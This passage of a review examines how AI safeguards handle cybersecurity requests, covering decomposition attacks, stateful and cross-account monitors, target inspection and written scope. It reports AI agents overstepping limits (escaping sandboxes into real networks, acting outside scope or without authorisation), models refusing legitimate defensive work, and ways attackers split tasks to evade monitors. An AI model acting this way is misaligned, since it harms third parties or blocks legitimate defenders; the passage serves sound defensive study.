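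So dividing a task made models more helpful in DecompBench and less helpful in 3R-Bench. The difference is that the model saw only one part at a time in DecompBench, with the history cleared, but saw the whole conversation in 3R-Bench and could combine the evidence, much as the earlier odds calculation combined many weak clues from a long history. A word search found that 57 of the 105 answers that changed from full help to refusal mentioned the earlier conversation, compared with 14 of the 298 that stayed fully helpful. Yang and colleagues devised the search after seeing the results and didn't validate it, but its findings fit this explanation.

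In the middle row, Isak and Dressman's models helped more than they did with a single prompt, even though they could also see the whole conversation. This is probably because the single prompt put all the parts side by side, so a conversation only delayed the evidence. In 3R-Bench, a direct question came with no such evidence, and the conversation added some. Isak and Dressman's measure also counts an attempt as successful if the model provides half of the components and then refuses the rest.

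The 3R-Bench comparison also has a weakness. By the final message, the scripted assistant had already supplied a limited proof of concept and the user was asking for another, which a model might refuse for reasons unrelated to recognising an attack. Still, the fall was even larger, from 78.0% to 39.0%, in a smaller repeat with 20 requests and five models.

### Who bears the extra caution

Seeing the conversation would be a clear gain if the models had become more careful only with dangerous requests. We can check whether they did using Yang and colleagues' counts by type of request. Each figure below covers 25 requests and eight models.

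| Type of request | Full help when asked directly | Full help after the conversation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 99.5% | 90.0% | −9.5 |
| Ambiguous | 72.0% | 49.5% | −22.5 |
| High-risk | 51.0% | 32.0% | −19.0 |

The models gave less help with every class of request, including 19 fewer full answers to benign requests. They cut back more on high-risk requests, so the gap between benign and high-risk widened from 48.5 points to 58. The gap between ambiguous and high-risk narrowed from 21 points to 17.5, a change that could be chance. The conversation therefore helped the models separate benign requests from high-risk ones, which they could already do, but didn't help them with the harder task of separating ambiguous requests from high-risk ones. The message about captions probably belongs in the ambiguous class, where help fell by the most percentage points.

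These classes also group requests rather than people, and everyone who posted the high-risk questions may have been honest. The wider gap is therefore evidence that history helps a model distinguish kinds of help, but the test can't show whether it also helps separate defenders from attackers.

The results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 together gave 113 fewer full answers after the conversations than to the direct requests, which is more than the net fall of 102 for all eight models. But more conversation history evidently doesn't make every safeguard more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra gave more full answers after the conversations, partly because OpenAI's filter blocked 29 of the direct requests to these two models and none of the conversations.

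In a separate test, Yang and colleagues put a refusal or an acceptance before the same request, scripted to look like the model's own earlier decision. On the ambiguous requests, the models gave full help 75.3% of the time when asked directly, 57.8% after a scripted refusal and 81.0% after a scripted acceptance.

Refusals have a more reliable effect than acceptances. When the researchers generated several answers for a smaller set of requests, full help again fell after a refusal, from 93.0% to 74.3%, but it didn't rise after an acceptance. Full help was more common after an acceptance than after a refusal, even when the accepted request had nothing to do with security. In a control with 20 requests, the models gave full help in 67 of 160 cases after a refusal, 108 after accepting an unrelated request about resetting a password, and 123 after accepting the same request.

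This behaviour is hard to defend as good use of the history. The user sent the same request each time, so the earlier refusal gave no new evidence about the user. A maintainer whose ambiguous question is wrongly refused once is more likely to be wrongly refused again. Plainly benign requests were almost unaffected and received full help in 397 of 400 cases after a refusal.

A longer conversation can also help a defender who uses it to explain the request. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, tested this with 398 requests that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose. The requests cover many subjects and are not specific to cybersecurity. For each one, the researchers listed the harmless information the user needed, then measured how much of it 14 models supplied.

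The models' first answers covered between 10.5% and 37.6% of the checklist. When simulated users explained their purpose, coverage over the whole conversation rose to between 37.0% and 75.2%. When the users merely complained, rephrased the request or said nothing of substance, it rose to only between 15.3% and 49.6%. The improvement therefore came mainly from the explanations rather than from persistence.

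But the explanations also led the models to give more harmful material. The researchers rated the most harmful answer in each conversation on a scale from 1 to 5. This rating rises a little in any long conversation because there are more answers to choose from. For all 14 models, though, it rose further when the users explained themselves. All of the simulated users were honest, so the study doesn't show whether a model would have given as much to an attacker who told the same story.

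### Detecting the parts one at a time

*Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses*, by Brown and colleagues, measures how well a company can detect a task split across several requests. They assume the attacker has a weak model without safeguards, which runs on the attacker's own computer but can't do the task alone, and access to a strong model hosted by the company, which could do the task but refuses. The attacker benefits if the strong model's answers to harmless-looking parts of the task let the weak model finish it. The company can see everything an account sends and can block the account, but it can't see what happens on the attacker's computer.

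Testing this requires questions that are hard for weak models, that safety-trained models refuse, and that strong models can answer when they don't refuse. About 1% of the computer-generated candidates met all three conditions, which left 50 multiple-choice questions on biology. The researchers made 15 more on cybersecurity. They counted an answer as correct if several strong models gave it.

The largest gain was in biology. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them, but the attacker got 50.6% right by splitting them up. The gain on the cybersecurity questions was smaller, partly because models refused fewer of them when asked directly. There were only fifteen cybersecurity questions, too few for a precise estimate, and answering multiple-choice questions about hacking doesn't show that someone could break into a system.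 The detection results are also mainly evidence about biology.

The researchers tested whether filters could distinguish parts of the refused questions from parts of questions that models answer freely. Without special training, Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored an AUC of 0.60, only a little better than guessing. After training on examples of these requests, it reached 0.76. It was better at detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering what it would normally refuse, scoring 0.71 before training and 0.89 after.

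Brown and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that individual prompts can't reveal misuse, and these measurements count against that assumption. By the formula given earlier, an AUC of 0.76 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.31 between the two sets of requests, so the requests differed and a filter could partly detect the difference.

Detection could well be weaker in practice. The harmless requests in this test came from an existing set of exam questions about hazardous knowledge, while the harmful ones came from questions that a model had rewritten to be more dangerous and more difficult. A filter might have learned to recognise the difficulty or the style. It would have had fewer differences to detect if the harmless requests had come from defenders who needed help with the same parts of a task as an attacker.

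### Monitors that keep a history

Brown and colleagues then built a stateful monitor that stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and judged them together. This raised the AUC of a large model, Llama 3 70B, from 0.71 to 0.86, but raised that of the smaller filter they had trained only from 0.76 to 0.79. Spotting a pattern across requests seems to require a more capable model than rating each request separately.

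The memory mattered most when the attacker's harmful requests were rare. The table gives the share of flags that were wrong when each monitor was sensitive enough to catch 90% of the harmful cases. (The paper labels these figures false-positive rates, but each one equals 1 minus the precision.)

| Harmful share of an attacker's requests | Wrong flags, judging each request alone | Wrong flags, with a memory |
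|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 84.4% | 81.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 98.5% | 87.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.7% | 86.1% |

With a memory, the monitor maintained its performance as harmful requests became rarer, but more than four in five of its flags were still wrong. A company could send such flags to a human reviewer or a slower model, but could hardly use them to close accounts.

Later monitors do better. The Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark, by Pramod and colleagues, includes 582 agent conversations in which a user splits a harmful task across several requests, and 583 harmless counterparts. It measures both the share of harmful conversations a monitor catches and the timing of its first flag. A flag is well timed if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the step that achieves the attacker's goal. The table shows results with Gemma 4, a fairly small open-weight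 model, as the monitor, with false alarms limited to 10% of the harmless conversations.

| What the monitor does | Harmful conversations caught | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's latest message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Reads everything so far and judges the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Reads everything so far and judges the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Picks out relevant passages and judges those | 93.2% | 49.5% |
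| Reads the user's requests and tool results so far, using a short prompt | 94.4% | 13.6% |

The prompt in the last row comes from Chen, Joshi and colleagues' 2025 work on lightweight sequential monitors, in which a model that is inexpensive to run rereads the growing list of requests each time a new one arrives. Pramod and colleagues reran nine of the prompts from that work. Asking the monitor to reason step by step left its catch rate about the same, at 94.9%, and raised the share of well-timed flags to 26.1%.

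A history helps, since every monitor in the table with a history caught at least 93% of the harmful conversations. The timing figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the test data. When they set the threshold beforehand, the share of well-timed flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

Almost all of the badly timed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues read a sample of 21 early flags and found that many concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one case, the conversation up to that point contained nothing harmful. A monitor that stops an intruder at that stage would stop the photo viewer's maintainer for the same reason, though a company that worries only about attackers might not mind. The 10% limit on false alarms offers little reassurance about this, because the paper doesn't describe the harmless conversations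 as security work.

The monitors also wrongly flagged conversations in which the agent had already refused. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent declined at the first harmful step. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these versions. If a company suspended accounts because of such flags, a defender whose request was wrongly refused could also lose access.

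### Attacks spread over several accounts

A monitor that follows one user at a time cannot track an attacker across several accounts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that extra accounts cost money, take effort, may require new payment details or identity checks, and can leave unusual patterns. They also note that Anthropic identified and banned the accounts behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

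A different approach is to compare requests across accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups similar requests from all users as they arrive. Once there is enough weak evidence in a group, a language model reads its most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of the traffic skips this step and is barely delayed.

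Their test is more relevant to hacking than most, because the attackers worked on practice exercises in breaking into systems. The attackers' coordinating model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of these exercises alone, but solved 36.7% to 40.0% when it could send parts of the work to a stronger model through several accounts. A standard monitor, which sees one conversation at a time, caught nearly every attack when all the parts were in one conversation. At a similar false-alarm rate, it caught only about a fifth of the attacks spread over accounts.

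The researchers then hid the attacks among ten or a hundred times as many ordinary conversations and adjusted both monitors to work as well as possible.

| Ordinary conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Ordinary conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
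| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows are the easiest to interpret. To catch 85% of the attacks, the monitor that compared accounts had to refuse fewer than half as many ordinary conversations. It was also faster, taking 25.4 harmful steps to detect an attack at the 99th percentile, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught only 68.3% of the attacks. An attacker can still do a lot in 25 steps, though most detections came sooner.

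False alarms remain a problem. In the researchers' example, there are 272 attack conversations among 27,200 ordinary ones. A monitor that refused 4.30% of the ordinary conversations would turn away about 1,170 of them. Even if it blocked all 272 attack conversations, about four out of five blocked conversations would be ordinary ones. Attackers probably make up much less than 1% of real traffic, and the monitor's advantage shrank as ordinary traffic grew.

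Grouping requests by similarity also depends on the parts of an attack resembling one another more than they resemble other users' requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten monitors when the parts lack this resemblance and the company can't link the accounts in any other way. None of the monitors could both reliably stop attackers who were free to try again and limit refusals of comparable harmless requests to 1%, even though one had perfect information about what each request would provide.

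A task split across several companies' models is even harder to detect than one split across accounts at a single company. A company might find out that two of its own accounts share a credit card, but it can't see requests sent to a competitor or the parts that an attacker completes with an open-weight model on their own hardware. Kothamasu and colleagues mention that attackers might use different models for different parts, but they didn't test a monitor against this tactic. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues compared many accounts, but at a single company. A monitor that pooled several companies' records might catch more, but it would reduce users' privacy.

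### The missing defenders

None of these experiments follows a defender through the whole loop of finding a flaw, fixing it and verifying the fix. 3R-Bench uses real security questions but places single questions in scripted conversations. The policy in Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' test allowed defensive security work, but the ordinary traffic came from coding and web-browsing tasks, so the monitor had little chance to misjudge a defender.

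Sun and colleagues came closest. They matched the parts of their attacks with 11,393 harmless requests for the same capabilities, which is why their result is much more pessimistic than the others. But none of their harmless users asked for all the parts of one task, so a company that could link an attacker's accounts could recognise the attacker as the only person who had collected the full set. Real defenders are harder to tell from attackers, because someone who finds a flaw, triggers it, judges its severity and then tries to break the patch will also ask for most of the set.

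The monitor that Isak and Dressman propose would have this problem. It keeps a list of the capabilities each user has obtained, such as a fake login page or code that sends email. It never removes anything from the list, and it flags the user once the list covers a chosen share of what a known attack requires. An attacker therefore can't easily evade the monitor by adding harmless requests. But an honest penetration tester would eventually collect enough capabilities to be flagged, and a maintainer's list would grow with every bug report. The harmless examples in their test were everyday ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks, so the test included neither penetration testers nor maintainers.

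A fairer test would give a monitor complete histories from maintainers and intruders working on the same program, and measure how early it could tell them apart. For the photo viewer, the two histories might not differ until both users already had the picture that crashes the program.

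## Experiments in which agents can inspect the target system

Keeping a history gives a monitor more information about the user, and an agent can also gather information about the target. Suppose the photo viewer's maintainer runs a picture-sharing website, and somebody asks an AI system to test its login page. A chatbot has only the user's description of the site, but an agent can load the page, read the server's replies, look at the site's certificate and see whether the accounts seem to belong to real people. In an environment check, the agent inspects the system this way before deciding whether to proceed.

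### Three classes of target

Jones and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and the AI security company Gray Swan AI, built their Cybersecurity Refusal Framework on this idea. They argue that current models refuse or comply based on how a request describes its target. A model may wrongly refuse if a private test copy sounds like a real site, or help with an attack if a real site sounds like a test copy. The researchers want agents to examine the target to work out what kind of system it is, and to weigh that with the user's stated intent.

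The framework has three classes of target:

- Always refuse: systems in government, healthcare, the power grid and transport, where an unauthorised test could cause physical harm or wide disruption.
- Always allow: obvious practice targets, such as a dummy server on the user's own machine.
- Depends on context: everything else, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge is most cybersecurity work.

### Refusing the toy and testing the real site

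Their benchmark covers flaws in websites and has three settings. In the easy setting, the target is a bare toy server with one flaw. In the medium setting, the agent sees a real organisation's website to which the researchers have added flawed pages. The hard setting uses nine unmodified real websites, and the agent may only explore them and then write a test plan. All the organisations belong to the "always refuse" class.

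Eight models attempted each of the 20 medium challenges five times at the sites' real addresses, for a total of 800 runs. Agents inspected the target and then refused, as the framework recommends, in only 18 of these runs. GPT-5.2 accounted for 13 of the 18, but it refused 62 times in all, so it made most of its refusals without inspecting the site.

The researchers also gave the toy servers realistic addresses to test whether the models would notice that the targets were harmless. The table compares refusals in the two settings, and each figure is based on 100 runs.

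| Model | Refused the toy server at a real-looking address | Refused the realistic site at its real address |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | At most 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | At most 5% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | At most 5% |

(Jones and colleagues give 0% for all six of the lowest models in their conference abstract, but the full paper reports 0% for only three of them.)

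Under a useful rule, models would refuse more often on the realistic sites than on the toy ones. Seven of the eight models did the opposite, so they separated the two kinds of target worse than chance. If models behave like this in practice, their refusals mostly hinder defenders who have built a safe copy, and do little to protect the power company. Dropping the refusals altogether would then help defenders and reduce safety only slightly.

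Differences between the prompts probably explain part of the reversal. For the toy servers, the prompt told the agent to exploit any flaw as fully as possible and set no limits. For the realistic sites, it described an assessment with a defined scope and rules, and asked for a report. When the researchers asked the models why they had complied, scope and authorisation were among the most common reasons. A fair comparison would have used the same prompt for both. The toy servers allow a cleaner comparison because the researchers changed the address but kept the prompt the same. Most models completed the exercises at an ordinary test address, but several of them refused every exercise when the address looked real.

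Agents rarely refused on realistic sites, and poor inspection explains little of this. After an agent's first look at a site, the researchers asked it whether the site was a production system or a test. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered "production" 85% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 74% of the time, yet neither model ever refused. In the hard setting, six of the eight models never refused, and GPT-5.2 refused 13% of the time. Those agents only wrote plans, which is less serious than an attack, though a person or a less cautious model could carry the plans out.

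The flawed pages on the benchmark's realistic sites belonged to the researchers, and the prompt allowed active testing only on those pages. An agent that investigated thoroughly enough to discover who owned them could reasonably have tested them, but the benchmark would have marked it wrong. The benchmark therefore measures how agents respond to a site that looks like critical infrastructure.

### What the target can't show

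Inspection can show an agent what a system is, but even a perfect inspection can't show whether the user has permission to test it. A hospital's security team and an intruder may both ask for a test of the hospital's website, and the agent will find the same website. Under the framework, the agent would refuse both. That may be the right choice for an agent that can't tell them apart, but it withholds help from defenders whose systems matter most. The framework doesn't specify what the agent should do about the picture-sharing site, which falls in the middle class, and the benchmark contains no targets from that class.

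Inspection is more useful when the user is honest but the agent has reached the wrong system. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real organisations that year during tests of their hacking skills, which were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, which was false, and set no limits on where they could search. The testers did not want to attack anyone, so checking their identities would not have helped.

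Anthropic first blamed the break-ins mainly on this false information, but later concluded that the models had also read the evidence in a biased way. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement for about 1%. The model could recognise a real system, but rarely did so once it had committed to a plan.

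Anthropic then replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise.

| What the researchers added | Runs in which Opus 4.7 still acted against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
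| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% only read pages or data. Information about permission therefore affected this model far more than information about whether the target was real, although this result comes from replays of a single incident. Mythos 5 also continued when the evidence that the system was real became stronger. It abandoned its original route only after being told explicitly that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

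Newer models take severely harmful actions less often in simulated versions of these exercises, where the only solution lies outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

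A model's correct guess that a target is fake is less reassuring if the model would have acted anyway. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), from AISI, reports that Astra often attacked while substantially uncertain whether its targets were real, and sometimes after describing a target as probably real. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that several models called the same services real at one point in a run and simulated at another. An environment check needs a rule for cases where the agent is unsure, and these agents often continued with the task despite their doubt.

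### Written scope

Professional penetration testers work from a scope, a statement of which systems they may test and what they may do to them. An agent can check each action against this scope. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) had agents test a university's real network, gave them a structured list of permitted addresses, and told them not to touch anything else.

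*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents stay within a scope that prevents them from finishing a task. It gave eight models 30 simulated tests of web applications. In one, the agent had to check whether an ordinary help-desk account could read a restricted ticket. The agent could succeed only by changing the ticket's owner, which the scope prohibited, so the correct response was to stop and report failure.

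The models stayed within scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 70.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 34.4%, although their success rates without limits were fairly close, at 81.1% and 71.1%. Trinity Large Thinking, an open-weight model, scored highest, but it succeeded in only 12.2% of runs without limits and so had fewer opportunities to break the rules. These scores are probably somewhat too low, because an AI judge identified many of the violations, and an expert who checked 50 of them confirmed only 36. Real tests also usually offer a permitted way to make progress, which should make violations less likely. Stating the scope in a formal document worked no better overall than stating it in a casual message.

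The timing of a reminder may matter more. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of its scope immediately before its next action, the model stopped 90% of the time, but only 40% of the time after it had worked for three more turns.

A company could have a second model check each action before it runs. In *ScopeJudge* (2026), Caldwell, Harley and colleagues tested this with 4,897 actions, of which five professional penetration testers had labelled 7.7% as violations. Seven of the eight checking models caught almost no violations when they saw only a general policy and the proposed action. When the models also saw the user's request, which contained the scope, all eight caught between 60% and 94%. The model that caught 94% flagged 19% of all actions, and about three in five of its flags were wrong. The testers disagreed about 11.9% of the actions, so no checker could agree with every tester.

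This is good evidence that deciding whether to allow an agent's action requires information beyond the action. But the scope in these experiments came from an honest user. An intruder can write a scope that names the victim's server, and an agent that stays within that scope will still attack the victim. A written scope, like a claim of authorisation in a chat, doesn't show that the owner agreed, so scope checks mainly protect third parties from an honest user's agent.

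Agents also exceed their permissions outside security work. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks and found that they acted without authorisation in 19.2% of delegated tasks. Ordinary job pressures caused more of these actions than malicious instructions. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce unauthorised actions, but asking the person in charge before finishing sometimes did.

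### Permission that software can verify

A signed authorisation could provide better evidence of the owner's consent. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes a digital one that names the client, the operator, the systems and the permitted actions, and expires at a set time. The software around the agent verifies the signature and checks every action against the authorisation. What the agent reads or concludes during the test can narrow its permissions but not widen them. When Opus 4.7 assumed that a real company must be part of the exercise, this check would have blocked actions against the company because its systems would not have been listed.

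Somebody first has to turn an ordinary agreement into exact rules. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) works through an engagement letter that allows tests of all of a client's subdomains, using up to 10,000 read-only web requests. The letter leaves open whether the agent may follow a link that redirects to another company's domain, and how to count batched requests. A person would probably ask the client, but the rules for software must cover these cases in advance.

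A signature also proves only who signed. An intruder could sign a grant for someone else's website, so the software has to check that the signer controls the target. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, already does this for its own testing agent. Its *Enable penetration test* requires customers to verify that they own every target domain before a test can start. But IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026) reports that the researcher Richard Fan got the agent to test websites that Fan didn't control. IANS still recommends enforcing scope and authorisation outside the model, where the agent's reasoning can't override them. If an intruder can't defeat the ownership check, it can separate them from the operator of the picture-sharing site even when both send identical requests.

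### Code with no live target

The original message about captions gives an agent much less to inspect. The photo viewer's code is public, so the maintainer and the intruder can each put a copy on their own computer and ask an agent to trigger the flaw there. The agent would correctly identify each as a harmless test copy, and the framework would allow both requests. Requiring proof of ownership wouldn't separate defenders from attackers either, because many people who find and report flaws in public code don't own it.

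A sandbox, which confines an agent to an isolated environment, can at least keep the test itself from harming others. Agents are getting better at respecting such limits. In simulated programming tasks that an agent couldn't finish without probing or breaking its sandbox, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. But a sandbox restricts only the agent, so the user can still copy the picture that crashes the program and send it to someone else.

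## Case reports from attacks and from working defenders

In most of the experiments so far, researchers played the attackers. AI companies and security teams also publish accounts of real attacks and refusals. One account can show that a failure happens, but even many can't show how often, because people rarely post about security questions that a model simply answered, and a company can describe only the attackers it caught. Most of the authors sell AI models or security services, so they stand to gain from particular conclusions.

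### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. The human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as the move from exploring a network to attacking it.

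The operators used a decomposition attack, dividing the work into tasks that each looked legitimate, and falsely told Claude that they worked for real security firms carrying out defensive tests. Claude complied with enough of the requests for some of the break-ins to succeed. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests Claude refused, so outsiders can't tell how much the refusals achieved.

Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, so the evidence that exposed the group had built up over time. It is less clear whether the first alarm came from one account or from comparing several, or whether a person or a program raised it. Anthropic was connecting accounts by the time of its investigation, when it spent ten days banning them as it identified them.

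The logs contained several clues that were not visible in any single request. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second. Claude was also taking in far more data than it wrote, from which Anthropic concluded that it was sorting through stolen information rather than explaining things to a person. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, added that the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein offered these patterns as reasons to suspect China, not as the way Anthropic found the group.

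Some of these clues would be less useful now. Many defenders run agents that work faster than any person could, so speed alone would flag them too. The choice of targets is probably better evidence, since few honest testers have permission to attack 30 unrelated organisations, including governments, at once.

Security specialists criticised the report for leaving out too much. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have reached them. A security consultant quoted in The Stack made the same complaint. Klein replied to CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately. The researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools could detect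 them. Anthropic's Logan Graham later acknowledged at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) that the company had seen no new methods of attack.

Critics also doubted how much Claude had done unaided. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, pointed out that readers still didn't know how often people had to step in or how reliable the model's work was. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up passwords that didn't work. Klein said that people had done the hardest part, building the software that ran the campaign, but estimated that without Claude the same work would have taken a team of about ten.

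Most of this criticism concerns how impressive the attack was, and hardly affects the finding that dividing the attack into smaller tasks got past the model's refusals. The missing detail is a bigger problem for the claim about detection, because outsiders can't check what triggered the alarm or how many honest penetration testers the same trigger would have caught. Anthropic also benefits if its monitoring looks effective. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state-sponsored group had used a closely watched American model, and suggested to CyberScoop that the group wanted to be seen. If so, the case is weak evidence of how well Anthropic would detect a group that was trying to hide.

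### What gave other attackers away

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work for Anthropic, analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts, but the paper doesn't give a number for each. It lists the attack techniques that each account had used Claude for and gives each account a risk score out of 100.

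GTG-1002 scored 100, but it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out because it linked its techniques so that Claude could carry out one stage after another. This supports judging a whole workflow. But the score includes the damage done, and Anthropic already knew that the group had broken into government systems. The sample also contains only accounts that Anthropic regarded as malicious, so it can't show whether an honest tester's workflow would look different.

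The same data give some support to request-level rules. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, which a company can prohibit without knowing who is asking. The share may be this high partly because Anthropic's safeguards look for malware. On its most capable models, Anthropic now blocks prohibited requests as they arrive, and it is developing ways to detect longer patterns, such as an agent working through many steps of an attack by itself.

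Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes more recent cases. It details what the hackers did but includes little about how Anthropic first noticed them. Its clearest account of a first clue is from a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, which involved no hacking and which Anthropic found after a tip from outside investigators.

Several of the hacking cases show why one request, or even one account, may not reveal an attacker. A group in China had Claude search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, and tested the results on copies in its own lab. Two of its members were students, and one had been an intern at a security company. A team that defends such products might work the same way, and an agent that inspected the target would have found only a harmless test copy. But the group was also separately trying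 to break into the same kinds of equipment at several government organisations, and only someone who could connect the two efforts could tell it apart from a team of defenders.

In another case, an intruder whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same intruder had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, this user was both a criminal and a real bug reporter, and so doesn't fit the division into attackers and defenders.

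Some attackers also hid their requests among those of honest customers. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to Anthropic. The activist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners, so most requests in a monitor's history of each customer would have been innocent.

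Anthropic found no hacking misuse of Fable or the more powerful Mythos models, and says the models' safeguards greatly reduce what hackers can do with them. That is some evidence that strict filters work. But the cases cover nine months, and ordinary customers could use Fable for at most three of those months. Attackers may also have avoided a model that would block them, as many defenders did.

OpenAI's published cases rely on outside information too. OpenAI (2025) connected a cluster of accounts with known hacking groups through security companies' reports and, in at least one case, through an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the connection came from a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals, where the users had posted evidence of their work. OpenAI may have used these clues only to identify the users, not to find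 them. The users in the Telegram case were asking for help with malware, so their requests alone were suspicious. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-known case of a blocked defender began with an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, the test of exploit writing. According to Antipov, OpenAI had switched off its usual filters to measure the models' full abilities. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* recounts that the models broke out of their sandbox and then into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

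Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but didn't yet know who was behind it. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and wanted AI agents to reconstruct what had happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the staff first tried leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the days they would normally have expected.

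Hugging Face later reported that the commercial models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The models therefore seem to have done some of the work, although the first account suggests they did none. Neither account makes clear whether the models themselves refused or a filter blocked the requests.

Hugging Face concluded that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". That is a fair description of what happened, but the company didn't necessarily need a way to prove who it was. Its staff were asking what a set of commands had already done. A timeline of the break-in and a list of the passwords to replace would have been very useful to the victim and of little use to most attackers. A rule based on how much the answer would help an attacker, instead of on the commands in the question,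 could have allowed much of this work for everybody. The exception is analysis of the exploits, because explaining how an exploit works can also help somebody reuse it.

The episode is weaker evidence that attackers get past the safeguards on commercial models. Hugging Face contrasted its own blocked requests with an attacker who was "bound by no usage policy". That turned out to be true because OpenAI had removed the filters for its test. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that its production safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. OpenAI was assessing its own product after the event, but the claim is plausible because its default filters reliably stopped exploit development in ExploitGym.

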